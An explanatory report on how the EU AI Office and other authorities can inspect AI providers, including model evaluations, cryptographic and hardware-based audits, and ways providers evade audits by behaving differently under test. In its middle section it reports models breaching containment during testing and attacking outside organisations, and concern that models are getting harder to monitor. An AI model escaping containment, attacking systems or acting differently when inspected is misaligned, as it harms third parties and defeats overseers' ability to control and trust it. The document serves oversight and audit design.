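The Office can send a company a simple request for information, in which it must give the legal basis, the purpose and a deadline. The company does not have to reply, but it risks a fine if its reply is incorrect or misleading. The Office can instead adopt a binding decision, without having to try a simple request first. The company must then answer, and it can also be fined for an incomplete answer. It can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union to review the decision. The Office can use either method to obtain documents, data and source code, although the two conditions for source code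 still apply.

A company also learns from a request what the Office is interested in. To prevent the company from deleting evidence, the Office can order it to retain all the data and documents needed to assess compliance. This is especially useful for logs, which a company may otherwise delete after six months. The Office can also order a company to provide access to its AI systems and explain them.

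The Office can use these powers on its own initiative or after a complaint, even before it opens a formal investigation. To open one, it needs reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, and it has to notify the company.

Officials can also carry out inspections, remotely or at business premises in the EU. On site, they can examine and copy records in any medium, question staff and record the answers, and seal rooms or files for as long as the inspection requires. They must tell the national authority beforehand and explain to the provider what they are investigating. If someone obstructs them, the national authority must help, calling in the police if necessary.

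Where national law requires a judge's permission to enter premises, the Office must apply for it. The judge checks that the planned measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, and may ask why the Office suspects a violation and how serious it is. But the judge can't demand the Office's case file or decide whether the inspection is necessary, so permission should be fairly quick to obtain. A company that thinks the whole investigation is unjustified must challenge it in the Court of Justice.

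### Requests and evaluations for general-purpose models

The Act has separate access rules for companies that provide general-purpose models. Article 91 lets the Commission request the documentation they must keep and any other information it needs to assess their compliance (RGPD, *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*). The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise on enforcement, can also ask the Commission to send a request.

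Article 92 allows the Office to test the model itself, after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations* gives two grounds for an evaluation. The Office can assess whether a provider complies with the Act if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also investigate EU-level risks from the most powerful models without first requesting information, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel.

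The European Commission's *Article 92* lists source code among the things the Commission can request for an evaluation. The Commission filled in the details with an implementing regulation, which has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Article 2 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to demand any access that suits the purpose of the evaluation, including:

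- the model's weights and source code
- the computers that host the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it
- every level of access that the provider gives its own employees

The Commission must specify in a decision what access it wants, under what conditions and by when. It can also set a minimum speed, since a provider could otherwise grant access that is too slow for the test. At 100 queries a day, for example, a test of 3,000 queries would take a month. The regulation also forbids technical or other restrictions that materially impede the evaluation.

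The Commission can require the provider to switch off any logging that could track the Commission's access, as far as this is necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. A provider that could read the test questions might train its model to answer them, or learn to recognise the evaluators. But without the logs, the provider has no record of what the evaluators did. If the two sides later disagree about how a test was run, or whether someone copied a file, they will have to rely on the Commission's own records, so the Commission would be wise to keep detailed ones.

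National authorities and the AI Office have noticeably different powers over weights and premises:

| Power | National authority, high-risk system | AI Office, AI system it supervises | AI Office, general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Only if other checks are insufficient | Only if other checks are insufficient | Available for an evaluation |
| Weights | Not mentioned in Article 74 | Not mentioned, but the Office can order access to the system | Expressly included |
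| Entering premises | Yes, under the 2019 regulation | Yes, within the EU | No such power in Articles 91 and 92 |

The 2019 regulation covers technical information about the product. A national authority could argue that this includes the weights, but a provider might contest that. Many providers of hiring tools couldn't hand over the weights anyway, because their tools run on another company's model.

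### Who can evaluate a model for the Commission

Few officials can analyse the inside of a large model. Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that the AI Office had 140 staff before its enforcement powers began, 40 of whom worked on AI safety. The Commission can therefore appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations. Under the implementing regulation, it can choose them through an open call, from a standing list created through such a call, or under the EU's procurement rules. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly.

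When the Commission assesses an expert's independence, it must consider whether the expert shares ownership, management, staff or resources with an AI provider. It must also consider the expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, and any earlier evaluations for the Commission. The expert must declare any interests, keep the provider's information confidential and maintain adequate security.

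A recent contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. This is probably necessary, since many people who can test advanced models learned how by working with the companies that make them. Providers can object to an expert in writing. The Commission may end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not qualify, so a provider can't easily delay an evaluation by raising doubts. The Commission may also end it if changed circumstances cast serious doubt on the expert's independence, or if the expert fails to protect confidential information.

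The AI Office is also considering longer evaluations from inside a company. The European Commission's *Call for participants* describes an "embedded evaluation" as one that gives outside evaluators employee-like access to a provider's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The Office will hold a workshop on the subject in January 2027. It has asked experts whether evaluators should see a company's internal-only models, incident records and monitoring systems, and when the company could delay or redact the evaluators' report.

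More than 100 researchers and practitioners have signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter to the companies that develop the most advanced models. The signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control and no other significant business with these companies, and they reject any payment that depends on the findings. The EU regulation is less strict about existing business ties, which it only requires the Commission to take into account. Stricter conditions make sense when a company chooses its own evaluators, because evaluators who want to be invited back have a reason to be lenient.

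### How the AI Office first used its powers

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, and its questions varied by company. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules, Euractiv reported. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said the Commission contacted developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

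This was an efficient way to choose targets, since anyone can see whether a company has published a summary. A missing summary is also better evidence of a violation than a missing audit was in New York, because the duty to publish one doesn't depend on how customers use the product. It isn't conclusive, though, because providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission also asked some developers of the most advanced models about security. It wanted to know how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen did not name the companies. She said some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

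The requests were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Under Article 75a, a company can decline to answer a simple request about an AI system. But Euractiv reported that model providers are legally required to answer, and that a provider that ignores a request can receive a second one and then be fined.

The next questions concerned two incidents. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. According to the Euronews report that Constantin relayed in October, both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, but the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

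The scientific panel contributed some of the questions after a special meeting on 9 October. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the two companies had to report every time a model breached containment, whether the breach affected the EU, and how they had since changed their risk assessment and security. According to press coverage summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

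The question about every breach could reveal the most, because outsiders know only about the incidents that a company disclosed or a victim noticed. Its answer is also the hardest to check. If a company reports three breaches, the Office can't tell from the reply whether there were three or 30. To find out, it would need the company's logs and alarm records, and perhaps interviews with staff.

According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, which could begin that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson responded that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. On that account, it had not yet used its power to evaluate either company's models. It doesn't have to open proceedings before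 using that power, so it could demand access to a released model while it decides whether to open them.

### Whether the Act covers models still in the laboratory

Both incidents happened during testing, before the companies had put the models on the EU market. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model's release. If the exemption covers these incidents, the AI Office may have no right to demand the records that would explain them.

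Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing. He also said it is "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape from a test as putting it into service, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the interview. He thinks the law's drafters never considered this problem.

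An unnamed Commission official accepted part of this, telling Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act "in the testing phase". But the official argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the case of Hugging Face, which has EU customers. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory. Virkkunen also considers the existing rules adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

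The comparison with a virus is a good reason to have such a rule, but it doesn't show that the Act contains one. The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Bloomberg's sources similarly said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Scannell's side could reply that a company has these duties only for models it has put on the market. Both companies sell other models in the EU, so a court might have to decide whether their duties for those models extend to a new one still in testing.

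The two cases could end differently because, on the Commission's theory, an escape has to affect the EU market. Hugging Face seems to meet that condition, but the Commission was still asking whether the breaches had affected any EU-based organisations. If none of Anthropic's three victims was in the EU or served customers there, the Commission would have a weaker claim to the records of that test.

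Even if the lawyers are right, the Office can still ask both companies how they secure and monitor the models they have released, and the answers may cover many of the same staff and safeguards. But a company could refuse to provide the logs of an unreleased model, and the Office could not evaluate that model before its release. If the Commission is right, the Office can demand the records once a model has escaped and affected the EU. But the Office would first have to learn of the escape, and it would depend on the company to report it unless a victim noticed the attack and traced it to its source.

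## Checking a provider's claims without exposing its secrets

Even when the law entitles an authority to a provider's code, data or weights, the provider has good reasons to keep them secret. But the authority can't rely on claims that only the provider can check. Legal and physical safeguards can reduce this conflict, and newer technical methods let a provider prove some things about a model without showing it to anyone.

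### What each side fears

At four bits per parameter, the weights of a model with 400 billion parameters take up about 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who copies them has the product without paying to train it and can train away its safeguards, and a fine cannot undo the copying. According to Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, Anthropic limits how much data can leave its servers so that stealing the weights would take a long time. A regulator that collected the weights of ten companies would have to guard them at least as well, probably on a smaller budget.

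The provider of a hiring tool has other worries, such as a rival copying its scoring method or applicants learning which phrases raise their scores. Its logs also contain the CVs of people who never expected an official to read them.

The regulator's best argument for access is that the fault may lie in the part the company wants to keep secret. If the company alone decides what is secret, it can keep an inspector from finding the fault. Showing a file to officials who must keep it confidential is also very different from publishing it. The lawyer Gauci (2025) argues in *Secrecy Without Oversight* that the AI Act blurs this difference and lets companies delay an investigation merely by asserting secrecy.

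Gauci relies on a February 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice about the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet. He says the court held that a trade secret does not justify a blanket refusal to disclose information, and that an authority or court, not the company, decides what the law protects. The case concerned an individual's rights under data protection law, so it applies to the AI Act only by analogy. But a regulator citing the ruling would have a strong case, because regulators have a duty of confidentiality that members of the public lack.

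### What the duty of confidentiality requires

*Article 78* of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. It also protects effective inspections, investigations and audits, so it does not put secrecy above enforcement. Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and using their powers. They must store it securely and delete it as soon as they no longer need it.

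Gauci objects that the Act doesn't define "strictly necessary". However, Article 78 limits what authorities may ask for and doesn't give providers a right to refuse. A dispute over how much data to hand over is more likely. If an authority asks for 50,000 past hiring decisions, the provider might offer 500 and say that is enough, although a sample of that size could easily miss a five-point gap between men and women.

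An authority can also lose evidence by deleting a model. An official who closes a case in 2028 and deletes the model can't compare it with the version on sale in 2029. Before deleting it, the official could compute a hash, which is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing a single character of the file changes the hash, but nobody can rebuild the file from the hash. If the provider later produces what it says is the 2028 model, the official can compute that file's hash and check whether it matches the one on record.

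In formal proceedings against model providers, the European Commission can now set a deadline for a company to justify its secrecy claims document by document. If the company misses the deadline, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. Gauci had proposed a similar rule with a 30-day limit. The Commission's rule covers what it may disclose from files it already has, so it doesn't help an official who is still waiting for a company's files.

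### Reading rooms, the provider's machines and vetted experts

In a supervised reading room, officials read code or documents on a computer with no outside connection and take away only their notes. Gauci recommends such rooms for AI audits. The Commission can use a similar arrangement when it accuses a model provider of a violation. The provider's outside lawyers and technical experts may see the unredacted file, in some cases only at the Commission's premises, but may not share it with the provider.

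A reading room makes copying difficult, but it also limits what an official can find. Suppose a hiring tool has 200,000 lines of code and an official can read 400 lines an hour. Reading all of it would take 500 hours, so a three-day visit would cover about 5%. If the official can't run the code in the room, they can't try it on test CVs either. They could easily miss a rule that affects only applicants over 55.

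Testing on the provider's own machines keeps the weights where they are and lets evaluators run thousands of test inputs. But the provider controls what runs on those machines, so an official may see the right model name on the screen while a different model answers. The provider might also read the test questions, and if the Commission orders it to switch off its logs, the evaluators need a way to confirm that it has. A fault found in such a test is good evidence against the provider, but how far a clean result can be trusted depends partly on the provider's honesty.

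Security vetting reduces the risk that an expert will leak or sell what they see, without limiting what they can see. But it can exclude the person who would have found the fault. For example, if only five people in a country can analyse a large language model and only one of them has clearance, the authority can choose only that person.

Article 78 requires security clearance in one situation, when police, immigration or asylum authorities are themselves the providers of certain high-risk systems, such as biometric ones. These authorities keep the technical documentation on their premises. The market surveillance authority can demand immediate access or a copy, but only its staff with the right clearance may read either. An academic specialist without clearance can't help them interpret the documentation.

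### How a zero-knowledge proof works

All these safeguards require either the provider to trust the officials or the officials to trust the provider's machine. Zero-knowledge proofs remove much of the need for this trust. These mathematical proofs let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) presents software that uses such proofs in audits. In its example, a bank shows an auditor that a credit score came from an approved model while keeping the model secret.

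The same method would work for a hiring tool. Suppose an authority has a set of test CVs and wants to know the tool's true score for each:

1. The provider commits to a model. It computes a hash of the weights and of the other files that determine the score, and gives the hash to the authority. It can't swap the model afterwards without changing the hash.
2. The authority supplies the CVs, and both sides record a hash of those too.
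3. The provider runs the model. Its software rewrites every step of the run as additions and multiplications of whole numbers, with reference tables for steps that don't fit this form.
4. The software encodes the record of the run as polynomials, which are expressions like 3x² + 2x + 7 but with up to millions of terms. They satisfy certain equations only if every step of the arithmetic is correct.
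5. The authority's software checks those equations at a few random points and accepts or rejects the score.

In symbols, the provider proves that it knows hidden weights *w* for which

C(x, w) = y

where C is the calculation, x the CV and y the score, and that these weights match the hash from the first step.

A few points are enough because two different polynomials of degree *d* can have the same value at no more than *d* points. If the degree is one million and the software picks one point at random from 2⁶⁴ possibilities, a false record passes with a probability of at most 10⁶ ÷ 2⁶⁴, or about one in 18 trillion. The provider can't choose convenient points, because the software derives them from a hash of what the provider has already committed to. Random numbers mixed into the polynomials prevent the values at those points from revealing the weights.

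The authority doesn't have to be present when the provider makes the proof, and it can recheck the proof months later. For the small models that Scaramuzza and colleagues tested, proofs were 21 to 33 kilobytes and took up to a third of a second to check.

### What proofs cost

Making a proof takes much longer than checking it. On an Apple workstation, Scaramuzza and colleagues needed 0.4 to 0.6 seconds to prove one result from a simple statistical model with 110 parameters, and 0.7 seconds for a credit-risk model with 7,800. These models normally run in a few millionths of a second, so the proofs were roughly 10,000 to 100,000 times slower. Image-recognition models took about 7.8 seconds whether they had 0.4 million or 3.5 million parameters, because the software padded them all to the same length. Even so, the provider of a simple scoring tool could prove its results on 3,000 CVs in about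 an hour.

Proofs for large language models were impractical until recently. *DiFR* (2025) cites one system that took 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. (Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.) Costs have since fallen quickly:

| System | Model size | Time to make a proof | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 seconds per run | Slow |
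| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | Does not hide the weights |
| FlashProve | 400 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | Short texts; checks one token by default |

The zkLLM figure comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve in November as a way for a provider to commit to a model and prove that a response came from it. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes the other new system and compares the two. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model normally. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) gives a figure of 71 to 93 times for FlashProve.

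A company could hardly afford to prove every answer it gave the public. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey from June 2026, therefore calls such proof systems early-stage infrastructure, not a replacement for ordinary systems. An audit needs far fewer proofs. Detecting a five-point gap between men and women takes about 3,120 applications, half from each group. At the measured speeds, FlashProve would need about eight hours on one high-end chip to prove that many results. Sable would need about 80 hours and cost about $200 at Solberg's price of 6.4 cents per proof.

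Each Sable proof reveals a little about the model's weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a secret model. Six audits of this size would come close to that number, so he recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, but 1,024 tokens is only about 750 English words, so a long CV with a job description might not fit.

Both systems also prove results for a modified model. Language models normally calculate with decimal fractions, and their rounding can vary between machines. Sable and FlashProve replace this with exact whole-number arithmetic, which sometimes changes the output. Sable's version chose a different next token from the original at 13.7% of positions in a standard text collection, and FlashProve's did so at 6.8% and 9.4% in two collections. An applicant near the cut-off could therefore pass under the audited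 version and fail under the one employers use. The authority should require the provider either to sell the whole-number version or to measure how much the two versions disagree on CVs.

Song proposes preventing the substitution by checking random parts of the calculation as the model runs. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation on every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the computation would make the proofs take about 6.6 times as much work. *Towards Verifiable AI* offers an even faster method, which takes milliseconds but assumes that different models leave distinguishable traces. An auditor would have to be confident that a dishonest provider couldn't imitate those traces.

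Researchers are also developing proofs about how a company trained its model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates how long such proofs would take for models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters. The estimates add up measurements of separate operations on artificial data, so a complete audit of a real model could take longer. The provider commits to the released weights once and can reuse that commitment in later audits.

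### How protected hardware runs a test

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor. The chip encrypts the area's memory so that even the machine's owner can't read or alter what runs inside. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety tests this way. The provider loads its model, and the auditor loads the test program and questions. The chip hashes what they loaded, runs the test, and signs a record of the hashes and the result with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's public certificate and confirms that the hashes match the agreed files. The signed result goes into a public registry.

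This kind of test hides the model's weights from the auditor and the questions from the provider. An authority could test a hiring tool on real applicants' CVs and receive only the totals for men and women. But the two sides have to agree on the test program in advance, because a malicious program could output the weights as its result. If women's scores are oddly low, the auditor can't inspect the model to see why, and needs the provider's consent to run a new program.

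Using this hardware takes much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite measurements of 1.05 to 2.13 times the normal running time, but these come from older image-recognition models and are only a rough guide for large language models. Providers also have their own reasons to adopt the hardware. Anthropic, for example, is researching its use to protect model weights and users' data.

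The auditor still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has broken the protection. Researchers have extracted secrets from protected chips by measuring signals such as timing and power use. Nvidia does not claim that the protection on its H100, a widely used AI chip, withstands sophisticated physical attacks. Such attacks are a bigger risk in an audit than in ordinary cloud computing, because the provider has a motive to cheat and may own the building that houses the chip. A neutral data centre would be safer, if the provider agreed to send its encrypted weights there.

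### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof or signed record shows that a particular model gave a particular result on particular data. If a provider tests its hiring tool only on CVs without career breaks, it can prove that the tool treats men and women alike on those CVs, even if the tool marks down career breaks, which women take more often. The authority should therefore choose the test data and reveal it only after the provider has committed to a model. Otherwise, the provider could adjust the model to do well on that data.

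A provider can also mislead the authority by repeating a test in private and presenting only the favourable proof. If a biased tool has a one-in-five chance of passing each test by luck, it has an 89% chance of passing at least one of ten independent tests (1 − 0.8¹⁰). To prevent this, the authority could require the provider to register every test before running it and to report every result.

Proofs are also poorly suited to discovering something unexpected. A proof about scores would not reveal an age filter hidden in the source code unless someone had already thought to test for it. A proof also cannot show whether recruiters read the CVs that the tool ranks low. A provider might still argue that, once it has supplied a proof, its files are no longer "strictly necessary". An authority can reply that the proof covers only one property of the system and that it needs the files to find out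 what else to check.

Finally, the model in the proof may not be the model that employers use. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the "deployment integrity gap". A provider could commit to a fair model, prove excellent results and run a different model for its customers, much as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to behave differently during emissions tests. An honest provider can create the same gap with a routine update, because any change to the committed files changes their hash, so the old proof no longer applies. A tool that changes every week would need a new proof every week, and the authority would still have to check separately that employers were receiving the version covered by the latest proof.

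## Detecting products that behave differently when inspected

An authority learns little from an inspection unless the product behaves the same way for the inspector as for everyone else. Researchers call it audit manipulation when a provider gives an auditor different answers from those ordinary users receive. A provider could run a fairer version of its hiring tool whenever an official logs in, or correct a few scores before handing them over. Each answer looks normal, so the inspector has to compare the product's behaviour under inspection with its behaviour elsewhere. Car regulators learned the need for this comparison after Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to emit less during official tests than on the road.

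### How road tests exposed Volkswagen

To go on sale in the United States, a diesel car had to pass a laboratory test in which it ran on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, wanted to know how such cars performed on real roads. It hired engineers at West Virginia University. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, fitted portable measuring equipment to three cars and drove them on motorways, city streets and mountain roads in California. Two of the cars also went through the standard laboratory test. These were the results for nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful pollutants:

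| Car | On the road | In the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 to 35 times the legal limit | About half the limit |
| B | 5 to 20 times the limit | Just over a third of the limit |
| C | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on mountain roads | Not tested |

The engineers had checked all three cars for faults and found none. They also started the road tests with warm engines, which should have kept emissions down. On a trip of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State, car B's emissions averaged six times the limit, but they stayed under it when the car drove at a steady speed on flat stretches.

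Thompson and colleagues did not name the manufacturers and limited their conclusions to the three cars. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified cars A and B as Volkswagens. The measurements alone did not prove cheating, since hills and hard acceleration raise any diesel's emissions, and car C also went far over the limit in the mountains. But they gave regulators a specific discrepancy to ask about. According to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, Volkswagen admitted the cause in September 2015, after the federal and California agencies investigated further and demanded an explanation.

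Volkswagen used software that recognised the laboratory emissions test. It identified the test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. When these matched the official procedure, the software turned the emission controls fully on. In normal driving it reduced them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports about 590,000 affected cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016.

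The American authorities' routine checks had not revealed the problem. Repeating the standard test on more cars would not have helped, because the software would have detected the test each time. A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would start screening for such software in its inspections.

### How the EU changed vehicle testing

European officials had known for years that cars polluted more on the road than in laboratory tests. The European Commission's own research centre reported this in 2011, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019). After Volkswagen admitted equipping 11 million cars worldwide with software that lowered emissions during tests, the EU sped up reforms already under way and added others. New models must now pass a road test for nitrogen oxides as well as a laboratory test. National authorities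 must check cars already in use, independent laboratories may run their own tests, and the Commission can test cars, withdraw approvals and impose fines.

The reform also set a minimum number of inspections. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) requires each country to carry out one test a year for every 40,000 new vehicles registered in the previous year, with a minimum of five tests. A country with two million new registrations must therefore do at least 50 tests. If a country does more than five, emission tests must make up at least a fifth of its required minimum, which is ten in this example. The AI Act sets no such minimum for hiring tools or any other product.

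Car inspectors can also get access to code more easily, because manufacturers must give them any software and algorithms the authorities consider necessary for their work. Under the AI Act, an official can demand a hiring tool's source code only if other checks are not enough, which is hard to show when the software is designed to pass those checks.

The European Court of Auditors found that the road test significantly reduced diesel cars' emissions, but the test applies only within set ranges of conditions such as temperature and altitude. The auditors warned that manufacturers might tune cars to do well within those ranges and pollute heavily outside them, and suggested that authorities also test beyond the official ranges. High costs may keep independent laboratories from doing many tests.

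The problem probably went well beyond one manufacturer. The ICCT later reviewed tests of European diesels built before the road test began, and found "suspicious" emission levels in 77% to 100% of tests and vehicle averages, depending on the group of cars. It based its threshold for suspicion on how engines should behave and how other cars performed. Like the original road measurements, a suspicious result justifies examining the software but does not prove cheating.

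The equivalent of a road test for a hiring tool is to compare its scores in an announced audit with its scores for similar applicants when an employer uses it. An official should also vary the conditions that might reveal a test, such as the account, the time of day, the number of CVs submitted at once and how polished they look.

### How Meta cleaned up the searches regulators used

A company that can predict what an inspector will look at doesn't need software that recognises a test. Reuters' *Meta created 'playbook' to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026) describes, based on internal documents, how Meta did this in Japan.

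In 2024 Japanese regulators were unhappy about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, including fake celebrity endorsements. Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity, which would raise its costs and reduce its revenue. Its staff realised that the regulators were judging its performance by searching the Ad Library, a public database of advertisements on its services.

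According to the documents, staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find scams in the library. They repeatedly ran those searches and deleted apparently fraudulent advertisements from both the library and Meta's services. The aim was to make problem content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Within a few months, staff were finding fewer than 100 such advertisements a week, and none in the last four days of the effort. A prominent legislator publicly welcomed the improvement, and Japan did not introduce the verification rule. Meta then drew up keyword lists for other countries.

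Meta denies misleading anyone. Its spokesperson, Andy Stone, told Reuters that deleting an advertisement from the library also removes it from Meta's systems, so fewer scams in the library means fewer on the platform. He said user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in the past year, and disputed that Meta had tried to stall regulation.

Stone is right that the deleted scams were really gone, but the regulators were using their searches to estimate how common scams were on the whole platform. Suppose 100,000 scam advertisements are running and the regulators' usual searches find 1,000 of them. If the company deletes those 1,000, the regulators' measure falls by 100% and the number of scams by 1%. The fall in user reports is better evidence of a general improvement, but Meta's figure is global and does not show how much the Japanese searches contributed.

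Regulators could have checked whether scams had fallen overall by using search terms they had never used before. If scams had fallen by 95% in results for the old terms but only 10% for the new ones, the old terms would no longer be a fair sample. Regulators could also have asked for a random sample of all advertisements shown in Japan, or compared the advertisement library with what volunteers saw in their own feeds. An authority that tests hiring tools with the same 500 CVs every year has the same problem, because providers will eventually learn which CVs they are. The European Commission can address this risk by making a model provider switch off logs of the Commission's access, but an official testing an ordinary hiring tool can't rely on that power.

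### How few answers a provider has to change

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues calculate how easily a provider can hide bias from an auditor who sees only the model's answers (*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, 2026). Suppose an auditor sends a hiring tool an audit set of 400 CVs, half from men and half from women. The auditor allows the tool's approval rates for men and women to differ by up to five percentage points, but the true difference on these CVs is six points.

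Approving one more woman raises the women's rate by 1 ÷ 200, or half a point. The provider therefore has to change only two answers to bring the gap down to five points. In general, the smallest number of changes is

m = (d − ε) × n_min

where *d* is the true gap, *ε* the gap the auditor tolerates, and *n_min* the number of people in the smaller group. The result has to be rounded up. If the audit set contained only 40 women, one change would be enough, because it would move their rate by 2.5 points. An auditor should therefore include similar numbers from each group.

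To catch such changes, the auditor can include verification queries, which are inputs whose true answers the auditor already knows from another source. For example, an official might have submitted a few of the CVs earlier through an ordinary employer's account. If the provider changes the answer to one of these, the official will notice. The chance of catching the provider is

1 − (1 − q × m ÷ n)^k

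Here *k* is the number of verification queries, *n* the size of the audit set, and *q* the chance that a verification query passes unrecognised. A provider that recognises one can simply leave its answer alone. With five verification queries, each with an 80% chance of going unrecognised, and two changed answers among 400, the auditor has a chance of

1 − (1 − 0.8 × 2 ÷ 400)⁵ ≈ 2%

Adding verification queries raises the chance of detection only slowly. Even if the provider recognised none of them, the official would need to know the true answers for about 310 of the 400 CVs to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the two changes. An official who already knew that many answers would have little reason to ask the provider.

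The formula also assumes that an honest provider's answers always match the ones on record. Repeated tests have shown that chatbots often don't meet this condition. If a tool's answers change on 5% of CVs without any cheating, an auditor with five verification queries has a 23% chance of finding at least one mismatch. A single mismatch is therefore only a reason to repeat the query.

Two changes are enough to hide the bias only because it is small. A provider with a 20-point gap would have to change 30 of the 400 answers, and the same five verification queries would catch that provider about 27% of the time. The method is therefore better at exposing the worst products than borderline ones.

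### Hiding the real questions among many others

The provider in this example can choose its two changes because it knows which 400 CVs count. Godinot and colleagues propose a protocol that keeps this from the provider. Somewhat simplified, it works as follows:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a larger set of, say, 2,000 candidate CVs.
2. The provider runs its tool on all 2,000 and stores the answers. It also sends the auditor a digest, similar to a hash, so that it can't change the answers later.
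3. The auditor secretly picks 400 CVs at random. To get each answer, the auditor sends an encrypted list of numbers, with a one in the position of the wanted answer and zeros everywhere else.
4. The provider's computer multiplies the encrypted list by the stored answers. The zeros cancel out every answer except the wanted one. The result is still encrypted, and only the auditor can read it.

Cryptographers call this private information retrieval. The provider never learns which answers the auditor read, and the auditor gets no more answers than in an ordinary audit. Retrieving an item from an eight-gigabyte database took less than four seconds, and 2,000 yes-or-no answers would take up a tiny fraction of that space. The tool runs normally, so the provider avoids the heavy computation that cryptographic proofs about models require.

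A provider that wants to cheat now has to spread its changes over all 2,000 CVs. It also needs a safety margin, because the 400 that the auditor picks may happen to show a larger gap than the full set. Godinot and colleagues give this formula for passing with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*:

m = (d − ε + √(2 × ln(4 ÷ δ) ÷ n_min)) × N_min

*N_min* is the size of the smaller group among the candidates, here 1,000, and *n_min* is still 200. For a 95% chance of passing, *δ* is 0.05 and the square root is about 0.21. To hide an excess gap of one percentage point, the provider would change about (0.01 + 0.21) × 1,000, or 220 answers. With the same five verification queries, the auditor's chance of catching the provider rises from 2% to 37%.

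The formula does not support this apparently large improvement, because it gives a number of changes that is *sufficient* for the provider to pass, while a cheating provider wants to know the fewest it needs. The usual normal approximation gives a better estimate of that minimum. If the tool approves about half of all applicants, roughly 80 changes are enough for a 95% chance of passing, and the auditor would then catch the provider only about 15% of the time.

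The provider might also accept a lower chance of passing. Ten changes bring the gap across all 2,000 CVs down to exactly the tolerated level, so the provider passes about half the time. Ten in 2,000 is the same share as two in 400, and the auditor's chance of catching it is back to 2%. A provider that changed nothing would pass about 41% of the time, because a sample of 400 can't reliably distinguish a gap at the limit from one a point above it.

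| Audit | Provider's chance of passing | Answers changed | Auditor's chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 known CVs | Certain, if not caught | 2 of 400 | 2% |
| 400 hidden among 2,000, by the published formula | At least 95% | 220 of 2,000 | 37% |
| The same, by the normal approximation | About 95% | 80 of 2,000 | 15% |
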